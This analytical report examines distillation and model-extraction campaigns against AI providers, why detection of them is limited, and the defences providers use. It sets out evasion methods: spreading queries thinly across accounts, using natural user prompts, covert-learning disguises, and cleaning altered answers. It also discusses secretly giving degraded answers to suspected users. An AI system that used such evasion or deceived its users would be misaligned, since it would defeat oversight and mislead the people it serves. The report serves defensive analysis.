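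The customers probably didn't know where their data was going. One of them, whom Anthropic believes to be connected with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance records about a single person to what seemed to be Kimi, and the records ended up with an American company.

Relayed questions are hard to catch with the detectors in the previous section, which look for an unusual mix of topics. Genuine questions from a chatbot's customers should look much like those from Claude's own customers. In such cases, links between accounts are likely to be more useful than the content of the queries.

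Purchased conversations are even harder to detect. SenseTime trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, who got them from applications and routing services that logged their users' exchanges with Claude. The users only wanted answers, and their exchanges became training material only when someone else sold them, so a monitor had nothing to find in the original traffic. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also singles out these purchases as difficult to stop.

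Anthropic says that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to collect conversations. This is plausible, but the hidden ownership is more suspicious than the choice of models, which is weak evidence of the motive. Any reseller might leave out Chinese models because its customers can already get them easily.

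### The American agencies' advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe extraction as the core of the companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement". (They also advise providers to alter answers to suspected extractors and to share intelligence.)

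The advisory gives the accusations official backing and extends them to StepFun, a company Anthropic had not named. But it lists models and skills without explaining how the agencies know about them, and some of its details are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025 and says DeepSeek used the results to train R1 and V3. The source models it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or the dates may be wrong.

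The list for Moonshot is also odd in places. It includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. The agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic says Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to a different model, Opus. The advisory is therefore more useful as a statement of what the agencies believe than as evidence others can examine, though none of this shows that the main accusation is false.

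### Denials and interests

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 through distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had copied from OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware. Moonshot's denial came before the September disclosures and concerned the origin of one model. The denial and the accusations don't flatly contradict each other, because a company could build a model largely through its own work and still train it on some of Claude's answers.

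Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment about Anthropic's accusations in October, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. China has publicly rejected the American claims and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used the claims as a pretext to contain Chinese AI development.

Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on other people's work without permission. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. This criticism may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

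The companies' interests could bias this evidence. They are accusing competitors, and they alone hold the logs and decide which campaigns to publish and what to count as extraction. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to defend American export controls on advanced chips, arguing that rapid Chinese progress partly reflects extraction and doesn't show that the controls have failed. These are good reasons to want outside checks, but weaker reasons to think the campaigns are invented, because the companies have acted on their findings at some cost. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue.

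### How much extraction contributed to Chinese models

Helen Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, accepted in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that there was strong evidence of extraction by Chinese companies. But she thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up with American ones, and considered other factors at least as important, including innovation by Chinese scientists. Extraction can speed up or replace some stages of training, but it can't produce a finished model.

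The Center for a New American Security thinks extraction matters more, partly because of how much data was taken compared with how much is needed. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI put the whole data set used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 on worked examples at 6.4 billion tokens. According to the think tank, even a third of the extracted tokens would exceed that data set "by orders of magnitude".

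That overstates the February evidence. A third of the tokens would be 50 to 133 billion, or 8 to 21 times the R1 data. DeepSeek's share was also far below a third. At the same number of tokens per exchange, its 150,000 exchanges come to 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 data set. Lambert's own analysis, Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also calls DeepSeek's reported use quite small and the impact of the three campaigns very mixed. Lambert adds that nobody knows how much the companies used Claude or other American models without being noticed.

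DeepSeek's use of Claude no longer looks small in the September figures. Its 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days are about 80 times its February total and would come to 110 to 300 billion tokens at the same length per exchange. DeepSeek may not have kept all of them for training, because some were requests it relayed for customers.

Even a large extraction campaign shows only that a company expected some benefit, not how much its model gained or whether the company depended on extraction. The think tank argues that competitive companies would be making a remarkable strategic error if they put so much effort into extraction without benefiting from it, and the agencies infer from the scale of the campaigns that extraction is the core of Chinese AI development. But extraction may cost very little, especially when the accounts run on stolen cards and credentials, so a company could find it worthwhile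 even if the benefit were small.

Measuring directly how much extraction helped a Chinese model would require training the model twice, with and without the extracted data. As the think tank acknowledges, outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding tests than on abstract puzzles. Extraction could explain this, since coding skill may be easier to extract, but so could companies' decisions to concentrate limited resources on commercially useful skills.

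In smaller experiments, Epoch AI found that distillation improved publicly available models on particular benchmarks, and Anthropic says its own research produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Extraction therefore probably gave the Chinese developers a real boost. The agencies' stronger claim, that extraction is the core of the developers' work, goes beyond the published evidence. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much extraction contributes before they fix new restrictions in place.

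### Enforcement figures and undetected campaigns

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens that extractors collected by around 90 to 99%. The results come from the company's internal evaluations, and Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to the campaigns, some of them less than two hours after a campaign began, according to the French news report *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* (Clubic).

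If extractors had been collecting 100 billion reasoning tokens a month, a 90% cut would still leave them with 10 billion, more than the entire R1 data set, while a 99% cut would leave them with only 1 billion. The percentage leaves out the visible answers, which remain useful for training.

Extraction can also fall at one company because extractors have moved to another. Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, then gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and to the leading model of another American company, which they thought had weaker protection. Anthropic can tell from its logs that extractors are getting less from Claude, but not whether they are getting less overall.

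Anthropic says its classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%. There is no corresponding true positive rate, and one can't be calculated from the disclosed campaigns because nobody knows how much extraction the companies missed. The 190 million exchanges in the September report would be 95% of all extraction exchanges if the true total were 200 million, but 19% if it were a billion.

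## What limits the detection of extraction traffic?

Nobody knows what share of extraction AI companies catch, but extractors can evade detection by spreading queries thinly over many accounts, asking for the same things as honest customers, or buying answers that somebody else collected. Providers also have so many honest accounts that even a low false positive rate causes many false alarms. Complete detection is therefore unrealistic for language models, though a detector can make extraction slower and more expensive.

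### Too few queries per account

The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 involved 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts, an average of about 667 per account. In OpenAI's case, 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fit the extraction pattern, an average of four each. Four extraction queries from an account give a detector almost no evidence, while 667 give it a fair amount, though still less than half of the 1,500-query window that Liu and colleagues used.

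The earlier example of averaging suspicion scores shows how much the number matters when the signal is weak. Honest queries again average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but extraction queries now average 0.2 instead of 2, so a single score is nearly worthless. If the provider sets the threshold so that it flags 0.1% of honest cases, the true positive rate for n averaged scores is

P( Z > 3.09 − 0.2√n )

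where Z is a standard normal variable and 3.09 is the value that it exceeds 0.1% of the time.

| Queries that the detector judges together | Extraction cases flagged |
|---|---|
| 4, from one account | 0.4% |
| 100, from one account | 14% |
| 667, from one account | 98% |
| 800, from 200 linked accounts | 99% |
| 800, from 200 linked accounts, half of them honest | 40% |

Linking accounts can restore nearly all the detection ability lost when an attacker spreads queries across them, but only if the links are correct. To find the links, the provider needs evidence from outside the queries, such as shared payment cards or matching schedules, and has to keep it for every account. Some of this evidence also connects honest users, such as colleagues who share an office network and a company card.

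Extraction is harder to detect in real traffic than in this example, which assumes that an honest customer's queries are independent of one another. A hospital that asks only medical questions may keep a high average no matter how many queries the detector collects.

Some models can also be copied with so few queries that there is little traffic to link. Suppose a provider builds a text classifier from a public encoder, which turns each text into 768 numbers, and a secret final layer, which turns those numbers into a probability. Anyone can run the encoder on their own computer, so only the final layer is unknown. The equation-solving attack on logistic regression then needs 769 queries, about as many as the average account sent in the February campaigns. The queries can be ordinary texts, as long as they are varied enough.

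Copying a whole image classifier takes more queries, though fewer than researchers used to think. Oliynyk and colleagues copied CIFAR-10 classifiers using only labels and pictures from an image generator. They sent at most 45,000 queries, about a hundredth of what comparable attacks had used. Sixty-eight accounts sending 667 queries each would be enough.

### Too many honest accounts

Extractors are rare among a provider's customers, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. If a provider has a million accounts and one in a thousand is extracting, a detector that judges each account once and catches every extractor will correctly flag 1,000 accounts. If it also flags more than about 0.1% of the 999,000 legitimate accounts, most of the accounts it flags will be legitimate.

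| False positive rate | Honest accounts flagged | Extractors flagged | Extractors among flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 135,864 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.3% | 2,997 | 1,000 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.011% | 110 | 1,000 | 90% |

Liu and colleagues measured the first two rates, for their adapted version of SEAT and for MMD. Their rates are for traffic windows, not accounts, so the table only gives a sense of scale. The third rate is the upper limit that Anthropic gives for its classifier. Even at 0.3%, three out of four flagged accounts belong to honest customers, so the provider can't ban every flagged account without investigating further.

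A real detector also checks accounts more than once. If it checked each account every day for 30 days at a 0.3% false positive rate, and the false alarms were independent, it would flag 8.6% of honest accounts at least once, or about 86,000. The true number would probably be lower, because the same unusual customers would be flagged repeatedly.

It is also difficult to show that a detector reaches the rate in the last row. A provider that tests n honest accounts without a false alarm can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.011%, it would have to test about 27,000 honest accounts without a false alarm. The 0.3% rate for MMD comes from about six false alarms in 2,100 honest windows.

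Tuning the threshold doesn't eliminate the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper bounds on the detection rate of stateful detectors for a general class of encoders.

A provider can raise the share of correct alarms by searching only groups of accounts where extractors are more common. Suppose all 1,000 extractors are among 20,000 accounts that have disposable email addresses and connect through proxies. At the same 0.3% false-positive rate, the detector would flag 57 honest accounts in that group, and 95% of its alarms would be correct. But this search would miss any extractors whose accounts look ordinary.

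### Honest customers who ask for the same things

A detector can also be wrong when an honest customer and an extractor send the same queries. The Frontier Model Forum lists common ways of extracting a language model's abilities and warns that each also has harmless uses, such as the honest uses in the table.

| Request | What an extractor gets from it | Who else might send it |
|---|---|---|
| Solve this problem and show every step | Reasoning to train a student model on | A pupil who wants to learn the method |
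| Criticise this solution and improve it | Clues to how the model structures its reasoning | A tutoring program that marks homework |
| Grade these answers and explain your criteria | A standard for judging another model's answers | A company comparing chatbots before it buys one |
| Answer these 10,000 prompts | A ready-made training set | A developer testing a new product |

Testing is especially easy to confuse with extraction because it is automated, repetitive and often about mathematics or code. This is why the simulated customer that sent the standard maths questions caused so many false alarms.

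Permitted distillation even has the same purpose as extraction. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when a company distils its own model or when an open model's licence allows it. A provider's engineers may send their flagship model exactly the traffic that an extractor would when they are making a smaller version of it. The provider can exempt the accounts it knows about, but it has to learn about them from a contract or a colleague, because the prompts don't reveal who has permission.

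An extractor can exploit this resemblance by sending prompts that real people wrote. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with a pool of prompts. 80% came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the rest were mostly questions about mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. One simulated extractor sent 1,000 prompts straight from the pool. Another used QEDKS, which generates questions from templates and then asks follow-ups. The detectors checked the queries in batches of 50, and the table shows the percentage of batches flagged.

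| Detector | Prompts from the pool | Templates and follow-ups | Honest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SEAT | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| PRADA | 5 | 0 | 25 |

The test was small. Each extractor supplied 20 batches, so 5% is a single batch, and the honest traffic filled only four. A detector that wrongly flags half of all honest batches would still have a 6% chance of raising no alarm in four. Larger batches might also have revealed something about the prompts from the pool. But MMD and SEAT caught every batch of template questions at the same batch size, so the source of the queries made a big difference.

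Natural prompts don't seem to produce consistently worse copies either. With models from the Qwen family, the copy made from pool prompts averaged 57.6% on six benchmarks, and the copy made with QEDKS averaged 63.3%. With models from the Llama family, the pool-prompt copy did better, averaging 61.1% against 59.1% for QEDKS. These scores only roughly indicate what the extractor gained, because the student models could already do much of what the benchmarks test before the extraction. In the Llama test, a copy made with 100 pool prompts scored 60.7% and one made with 10,000 scored 60.5%.

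### Answers that travel by another route

A detector can only examine traffic that reaches it, and several ordinary business arrangements keep traffic away or remove the information it needs.

A reseller may send the requests of thousands of customers through one account. If one of those customers is extracting the model, the others' requests dilute the extraction queries, as in the mixed windows that were hard for MMD. If the provider bans the account, every honest customer behind it loses access too. The provider could require resellers to attach a separate identifier to each customer's requests, which should work with an honest reseller. But the operators of the grey-market "transfer stations" that Tom's Hardware describes could invent the identifiers.

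When a model is served through a cloud company and only that company sees the requests, the cloud company has to run the detector. An extractor with 500 accounts with the cloud company and 500 with the model's developer would look half as large to each, unless they compare records.

Privacy terms can also limit detection. If a contract forbids the provider from keeping prompts, the provider can still check each one as it arrives but can't compare it with earlier ones. The provider could instead turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its content, add them to a running average for the account, and delete the text. The average would still show, for example, that an account asks almost entirely about organic chemistry. However, nobody could later review what the customer had asked, and some contracts might forbid keeping even the average.

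Query detectors cannot detect copying from purchased logs, because the conversations in them come from genuine users. Even a detector with a 100% true positive rate would have no extraction queries to flag.

Purchased logs contain only the questions that users happened to ask, so a developer whose model is bad at one kind of programming can't order 50,000 exchanges about it. The logs also leave out any reasoning that the provider hid from those users. A developer who wants exchanges on a chosen topic or the hidden reasoning still has to send queries, as Xiaomi did when it replayed its customers' saved sessions to Claude, and a monitor can look for those queries.

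### Attackers who learn from the detector

Researchers usually test a detector against attacks that others designed before it existed. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed how misleading such tests can be by studying four stateful detectors, including the early one by Chen and colleagues. The attackers in this study were trying to create adversarial examples rather than copy the model.

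Feng and colleagues mainly observed that a detector reveals information whenever it acts. An attacker learns from a refused query or a banned account that two inputs were too close, and from an accepted query that two inputs were far enough apart. The attacker can use the first queries to estimate where the limit lies and then keep later ones outside it. Attacks that had succeeded almost 0% of the time against the best detectors succeeded almost 100% of the time on several data sets once adapted this way, with the detectors still on and a practical number of queries. Feng and colleagues then tried several modifications to the detectors, but the attacks still had a high success rate.

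One of the four, Blacklight, had seemed particularly strong. Like AdvQDet, it compares each picture with those of all users. Its developers had calculated that even the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for the daily deletion of old records. The estimate did not cover attackers who learned to evade detection.

The result carries over to extraction only in part. None of the four detectors, as Feng and colleagues describe them, used an encoder trained against deliberately chosen changes, so the experiments don't show that SEAT would fail in the same way. An extractor also gets poorer feedback when a detector judges whole windows, because if a ban comes days later and after 1,500 queries, the extractor can't tell which of them caused it. But someone copying a language model can change the subject with every prompt, whereas someone searching for an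 adversarial example has to stay near one picture. Such an extractor may not need to learn anything about the detector. In the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, prompts from the pool escaped detection almost completely without any attempt to adapt them.

### A proof about detectors that only watch queries

These experiments leave open whether a cleverer detector could succeed. For some kinds of model, cryptography gives a partial answer.

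In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) asked whether someone can learn a function by querying it while an observer who sees every query and answer learns almost nothing. Their main example is a biologist whose experiments are public. They also point out that a program monitoring a hosted model is in the observer's position.

The basic trick is easiest to see with a parity function. A secret string of bits, k, selects some of the input's bits, and the function returns 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1. Suppose k is 1010, which selects the first and third bits. A learner who wants to know whether k selects the first bit could send 1000, but the observer would understand that query at once. The learner disguises it instead:

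1. The learner sends some random inputs, including 0110 and 1101. The answer to both is 1.
2. The learner adds these two inputs bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, and gets 1011. Flipping one randomly chosen bit, here the second, gives the mask 1111.
3. The learner adds the mask to 1000 and sends the result, 0111. The answer is 1.
4. Parities add up in the same way as the inputs. The answer to 0111 is therefore the answer to 1000, plus the two earlier answers (1 + 1 = 0), plus the effect of the flipped bit, which is 0 because k doesn't select it. So the answer to 1000 must be 1, and k selects the first bit.

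If the flipped bit had been one that k selects, the learner would have got the wrong answer, so the method only works when few bits are flipped. The observer sees 0110, 1101 and 0111 but doesn't know which inputs the learner combined or which bit was flipped. Anyone could try every possibility with four bits, but with thousands, telling the disguised queries from random ones would require an efficient solution to learning parity with noise (LPN), the problem of finding k from random inputs when some of the answers are wrong. Cryptographers believe no such solution exists, but they haven't proved it.

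Under Canetti and Karchmer's definition, the observer is ignorant if a program given only random inputs and their answers can produce a fake record of the exchange that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real one. They met this definition for noisy parity functions and for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. The result for trees needs a stronger assumption, that even algorithms allowed somewhat less than exponential time can't solve LPN.

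In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Karchmer turned this into a theorem about monitoring defences that look for extraction in the distribution of a customer's queries. Such a defence is "complete" if honest customers can use the model freely, and "sound" if it catches extractors before they can reconstruct the model. The theorem covers models that can be computed by a decision tree of polynomial size, which is a tree whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. If the stronger LPN assumption is true, no efficient defence for these models can be sound while also meeting a basic form of completeness.

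Suppose honest customers send random inputs and the detector flags 0.3% of these customers. Disguised queries look random to every efficient program, including the detector, so it will flag about 0.3% of extractors too. If it flagged noticeably more, it could be used to break the LPN assumption. The extractor doesn't need to know how the detector works or react to it.

Covert learning defeats a filter that allows only honest-looking queries, because its disguised queries pass the filter and teach the extractor more than honest ones would. Karchmer's paper also explains why people might have expected such a filter to work. If a model is hard to learn from honest queries, an extractor limited to queries that look honest would seem unable to copy it.

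The theorem doesn't rule out effective monitoring of a language model, because nobody has shown that a decision tree of manageable size can compute such a model. The disguise also scrambles the input, which goes unnoticed if honest inputs are random bits but would turn a prompt into gibberish that a detector could easily notice. Karchmer extended the attack to honest inputs that aren't uniformly random, but their features still have to be independent, which words in a sentence are not, and the model can depend on only a few of them (roughly ten out of a thousand). The theorem also covers only the distribution of the queries, so it doesn't apply to payment records, identity checks or query limits.

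According to *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025), covert learning is meaningful only where random examples aren't enough to learn efficiently. But a student model can learn a lot from a teacher's answers to ordinary prompts, so an extractor has little reason to disguise its queries. The benchmark with real user prompts is therefore more relevant to chatbots than the theorem, even though the benchmark had only four batches of honest traffic.

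### Making extraction slow and expensive

A detector may be good enough for a provider even if it falls far short of soundness in Karchmer's sense. Collecting 16 million answers takes 24,000 accounts at 667 requests each, or four million accounts at four requests each. A detector that catches the first pattern but misses the second therefore forces an extractor to use 167 times as many accounts. Evading detection can also spoil the copy, as it did when Liu and colleagues selected queries to evade MMD.

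A detector that misses an extractor on most days can still have a large effect. If an account sends 280 requests a day, the average in one of Zhipu's campaigns, and the provider has a 10% chance of catching it each day, the account lasts ten days on average and yields 2,800 answers. If the daily chance rises to 50%, the account lasts two days on average and yields 560, so the extractor needs five times as many accounts to collect the same number of answers.

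How much this hinders an extractor depends on how quickly it can replace accounts, and Alibaba needed little time to replace thousands. Blacklight's three years and the extra accounts needed against SEAT are also estimates for particular attackers, and someone may find a method that takes less time or fewer accounts.

Tom's Hardware similarly expects the American agencies' recommendations to make extraction harder and more expensive, but not to stop it everywhere. However, only companies that have to send their own queries bear the added cost. A company that buys logs pays the vendor's price however good the detector is, so better detection will probably lead more companies to buy logs.

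## What can a provider do with traffic it has flagged?

A provider that has flagged an account can close it, slow it down, check the user's identity, or make its answers less useful for training. Each of these measures harms honest customers when the flag is wrong. Identity checks do the least harm and secretly wrong answers the most. Wrong answers may harm an honest user more than an extractor, who can test them before training on them.

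| Response | Cost to an extractor | Cost to an honest customer flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The price of a new account | All access, until an appeal succeeds |
| Rate limit | More accounts or more time | Delays |
| Identity check | A credible identity for each account | Some time and privacy |
| Altered answers | A worse training set, or the work of cleaning it | Errors that the customer may not notice |
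| Withheld reasoning | Extra training | Less insight into how the model reached its answer |

### Bans, rate limits and identity checks

Providers routinely ban accounts. OKDiario reports that OpenAI acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026. A ban is more effective when it covers the extractor's whole network, because no accounts remain to take over the traffic. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that after the July campaign against OpenAI's models peaked, the company found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users and disrupted the whole cluster.

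A larger cluster is more likely to contain someone who merely used a similar prompt. If a business has built a product on the model, that product could stop working that day. The business would at least know what had happened, and could appeal or move to a competitor.

A rate limit is a milder response. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, distinguish an extractor's query budget, the total number of requests, from its data budget, the number of different prompts available. Rate limits reduce the query budget. With a limit of 100 requests per account per day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500 on its busiest day. The same limit would not have affected the Moonshot accounts that each sent about six requests a day, but a developer would have needed 100 days to run a test of 10,000 prompts.

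Identity checks give honest customers a way to show that they were flagged by mistake. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that extractors most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. However, students and new companies are also the customers least likely to have the paperwork. A check is still a good first response to weak evidence, partly because it lets the provider ask what the traffic is for. The customer may have permission to distil, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) notes that OpenAI and some other developers offer business customers tools for it.

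None of this stops an extractor who can use other people's identities or query through a reseller. Some providers may therefore prefer to leave a flagged account open and make its answers less useful.

### Wrong answers to unfamiliar images

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, proposed giving wrong answers to images that don't resemble the training data. Their defence judges each image by the served model's confidence, so it needs no account history. They first trained the model to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. They also trained a second model, the misinformation model, to give incorrect answers. The customer receives a blend of the two:

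y′ = (1 − α) f(x) + α m(x), where α = 1 / (1 + e^(1000 (p − τ)))

Here f is the served model, m the misinformation model, p the highest probability that f gives to any class, and τ a threshold. The formula blends the outputs of f and m, but the factor of 1,000 makes the answer change almost completely from one to the other within a narrow range around τ. If τ is 0.6, an image with p = 0.605 gets an answer that is more than 99% from f, while one with p = 0.595 gets an answer that is more than 99% from m.

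On Flowers-17, a set of photographs of 17 kinds of flower, the defense lowered the served model's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%, so honest customers got about five times as many wrong answers. At that setting, the KnockoffNets attack produced a copy with only 14.3% accuracy, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Gentler settings harmed honest customers much less. Across their tests, Kariyappa and Qureshi reduced the accuracy of copies by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for honest customers by less than 0.5%.

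The extra errors fall on customers whose pictures are already hard for the model to classify, such as a blurred photograph or a rare variety. Without the defence, those customers could treat low confidence as a warning. An extractor can use the same warning to discard suspicious answers, so Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest adjusting the probabilities until genuine answers and misinformation look equally confident. This adjustment would remove the warning for honest customers too.

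### Probabilities that misdirect training

Prediction poisoning, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, introduced, doesn't try to identify suspicious images. It changes the probabilities in every answer so that a copy trained on them learns in the wrong direction:

1. For each class, the defence considers an extreme answer that gives the class a probability of 100%.
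2. It uses a stand-in for the attacker's copy to calculate how training on each extreme answer would change the copy's weights. It picks the one whose direction differs most from that of the true answer.
3. It mixes as much of this extreme answer into the true one as a preset limit allows.

Suppose the true probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the defence picks the third class. Mixing in 30% of the extreme answer gives 0.49, 0.14 and 0.37. The first class still has the highest probability, so a customer who wants only the label gets the same result. But a customer who sends an image to a human reviewer whenever its highest probability is below 0.60 would review this one unnecessarily. Mixing in 50% gives 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55, which makes the label wrong because the third class now has the highest probability.

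Orekondy and colleagues' prediction poisoning, which alters the probabilities a model returns, cut the accuracy of copies by 30–53% on handwritten digits and by 13–28% on CUB200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, while reducing the served model's accuracy by 1–2%. But the altered probabilities still resemble the true ones. When Kariyappa and Qureshi strengthened the poisoning until the served model's accuracy fell to zero, copies of the digit and flower models still reached nearly 50%. Kariyappa and Qureshi's own defence held the flower copy to 14.3% at a setting where prediction poisoning left it at 63.6%.

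### Text that makes a poor lesson

A chatbot's customers see text instead of class probabilities, so a provider has to change the words. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this as the model writes. A language model normally gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random. Antidistillation sampling makes a token more likely if training on it would probably harm a student model.

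The provider can't see the attacker's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. Before serving any answers, it calculates the change in the proxy's weights that would most quickly make it worse at a chosen task, such as maths, and saves a second copy of the proxy with a tiny step in that direction. For each possible token t, it then compares the two:

Δ(t) = [ log p_worse(t) − log p_proxy(t) ] / ε

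where ε is the size of the step. Δ is positive for tokens that the worsened proxy favours more than the ordinary one. The served model draws the next token with a probability proportional to

exp( log p_teacher(t) / τ + λ Δ(t) )

where τ is now the temperature, the usual setting for randomness, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose τ is 1 and the model would choose between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and that Δ is −1 for the first and +1 for the second. With λ = 0.1, the probabilities become 55% and 45%. With λ = 0.5, they become 36% and 64%, so the model usually writes the token it would otherwise have considered second best.

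In tests on maths problems, the teacher could still get 70% right while its students did worse than before they had learned from it. Savani and colleagues had to let the teacher's accuracy fall to 20% to do the same damage by raising the temperature alone. The student and the proxy came from different model families, which suggests that the provider doesn't have to guess the attacker's model exactly.

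Altering answers still makes the teacher much less accurate. Libon and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at 20% for the teacher and about 40% for the student. Few customers would accept such a loss in a maths tutor. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, think that even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a provider to deploy. A provider could limit the loss by altering answers only for flagged accounts, but many of those accounts may belong to honest users.

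### Undoing the changes

An extractor can try to repair altered answers before training on them. *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack on classifiers that detects whether a defence has altered the answers and then tries to restore the originals.

In the example above, an attacker who knew that 30% of the poisoned answer came from an extreme answer for the third class could recover the original probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 exactly by subtracting 0.30 from the third probability and dividing all three by 0.70. In practice, the attacker has to estimate both the class and the percentage. Adaptive misinformation should be harder to reverse, because an answer that comes almost entirely from the misinformation model contains very little of the original.

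Antidistillation sampling tends to produce repetitive passages. Libon and colleagues deleted these from the collected answers, and a student model trained on what remained was much more accurate than in the original tests. This required no further queries or knowledge of the defence. An extractor with queries to spare can also repeat a question when the first answer is wrong.

Further training may make even this unnecessary. Javaheri and colleagues point out that earlier tests measured the student immediately after distillation, whereas a serious developer would continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers to questions with checkable solutions and the training program reinforces the correct ones. The researchers applied antidistillation sampling at strengths that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained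 at the two weaker settings did almost as well as a student that had learned from unaltered answers. They also did better than a student trained by reinforcement learning alone, so the altered answers had still helped. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, mainly because the teacher had become so inaccurate.

The student model in that experiment had only half a billion parameters and was learning maths. Reinforcement learning might repair less in subjects where a program can't check the answer, but extractors have mostly wanted skills such as coding, where automatic checking is possible.

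### Altering answers in secret

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected extractors to make extraction less rewarding. According to the agencies, Chinese companies' systems switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Unlike a ban, altered responses may go unnoticed, in which case the extractor has no reason to switch and may waste far more money on training than on the queries.

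But the agencies also say that these companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Someone collecting maths answers can compare them with known solutions, and someone collecting code can run it. An honest user often has no solution to compare with. If an alteration lowers the share of correct answers from 90% to 72%, a user who asks 50 questions gets about 14 wrong answers instead of five. Users who don't know about the alteration may put faulty code into a product or act on bad medical information, when they could have double-checked the answers or used another provider.

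Even a correctly flagged account may carry requests from honest people. Moonshot passed its own customers' questions to Claude, and proxy networks mix extraction requests with ordinary ones. If the provider altered its answers, these people would receive them too and couldn't find out why they were bad.

Deliberate errors are therefore very hard to justify on suspicion alone. They are easier to justify when used against a network that the provider has confirmed by other means and that seems to carry only extraction traffic, where a ban would just prompt the extractor to open new accounts.

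A provider can alter a response while leaving the answer correct. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) rewrite the model's reasoning either to make it less useful for training or to embed a watermark. A watermark could help a provider show later that another company had trained on its answers, and it does little harm to a wrongly flagged customer. However, paraphrasing often destroys such patterns. Providers already make similar changes. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that Anthropic's API silently added invented tool definitions to the model's instructions. Presumably the aim was to contaminate any training data that an extractor made from the sessions.

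### Withholding the reasoning

To defend against copying, providers hide most of a model's reasoning from all customers, whether or not they have flagged their traffic. Customers usually get a summary instead, which makes it harder for them to check how the model reached its answer.

OpenAI tested how much a model's hidden reasoning helps a copier. It trained two versions of one pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, one with the teacher's exact reasoning and the other with only what users see. After this first stage, the student trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After further training with reinforcement learning, it did better only when the students could use the most computation OpenAI allowed per task. With less computation, the student trained on visible material did better, according to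 OKDiario.

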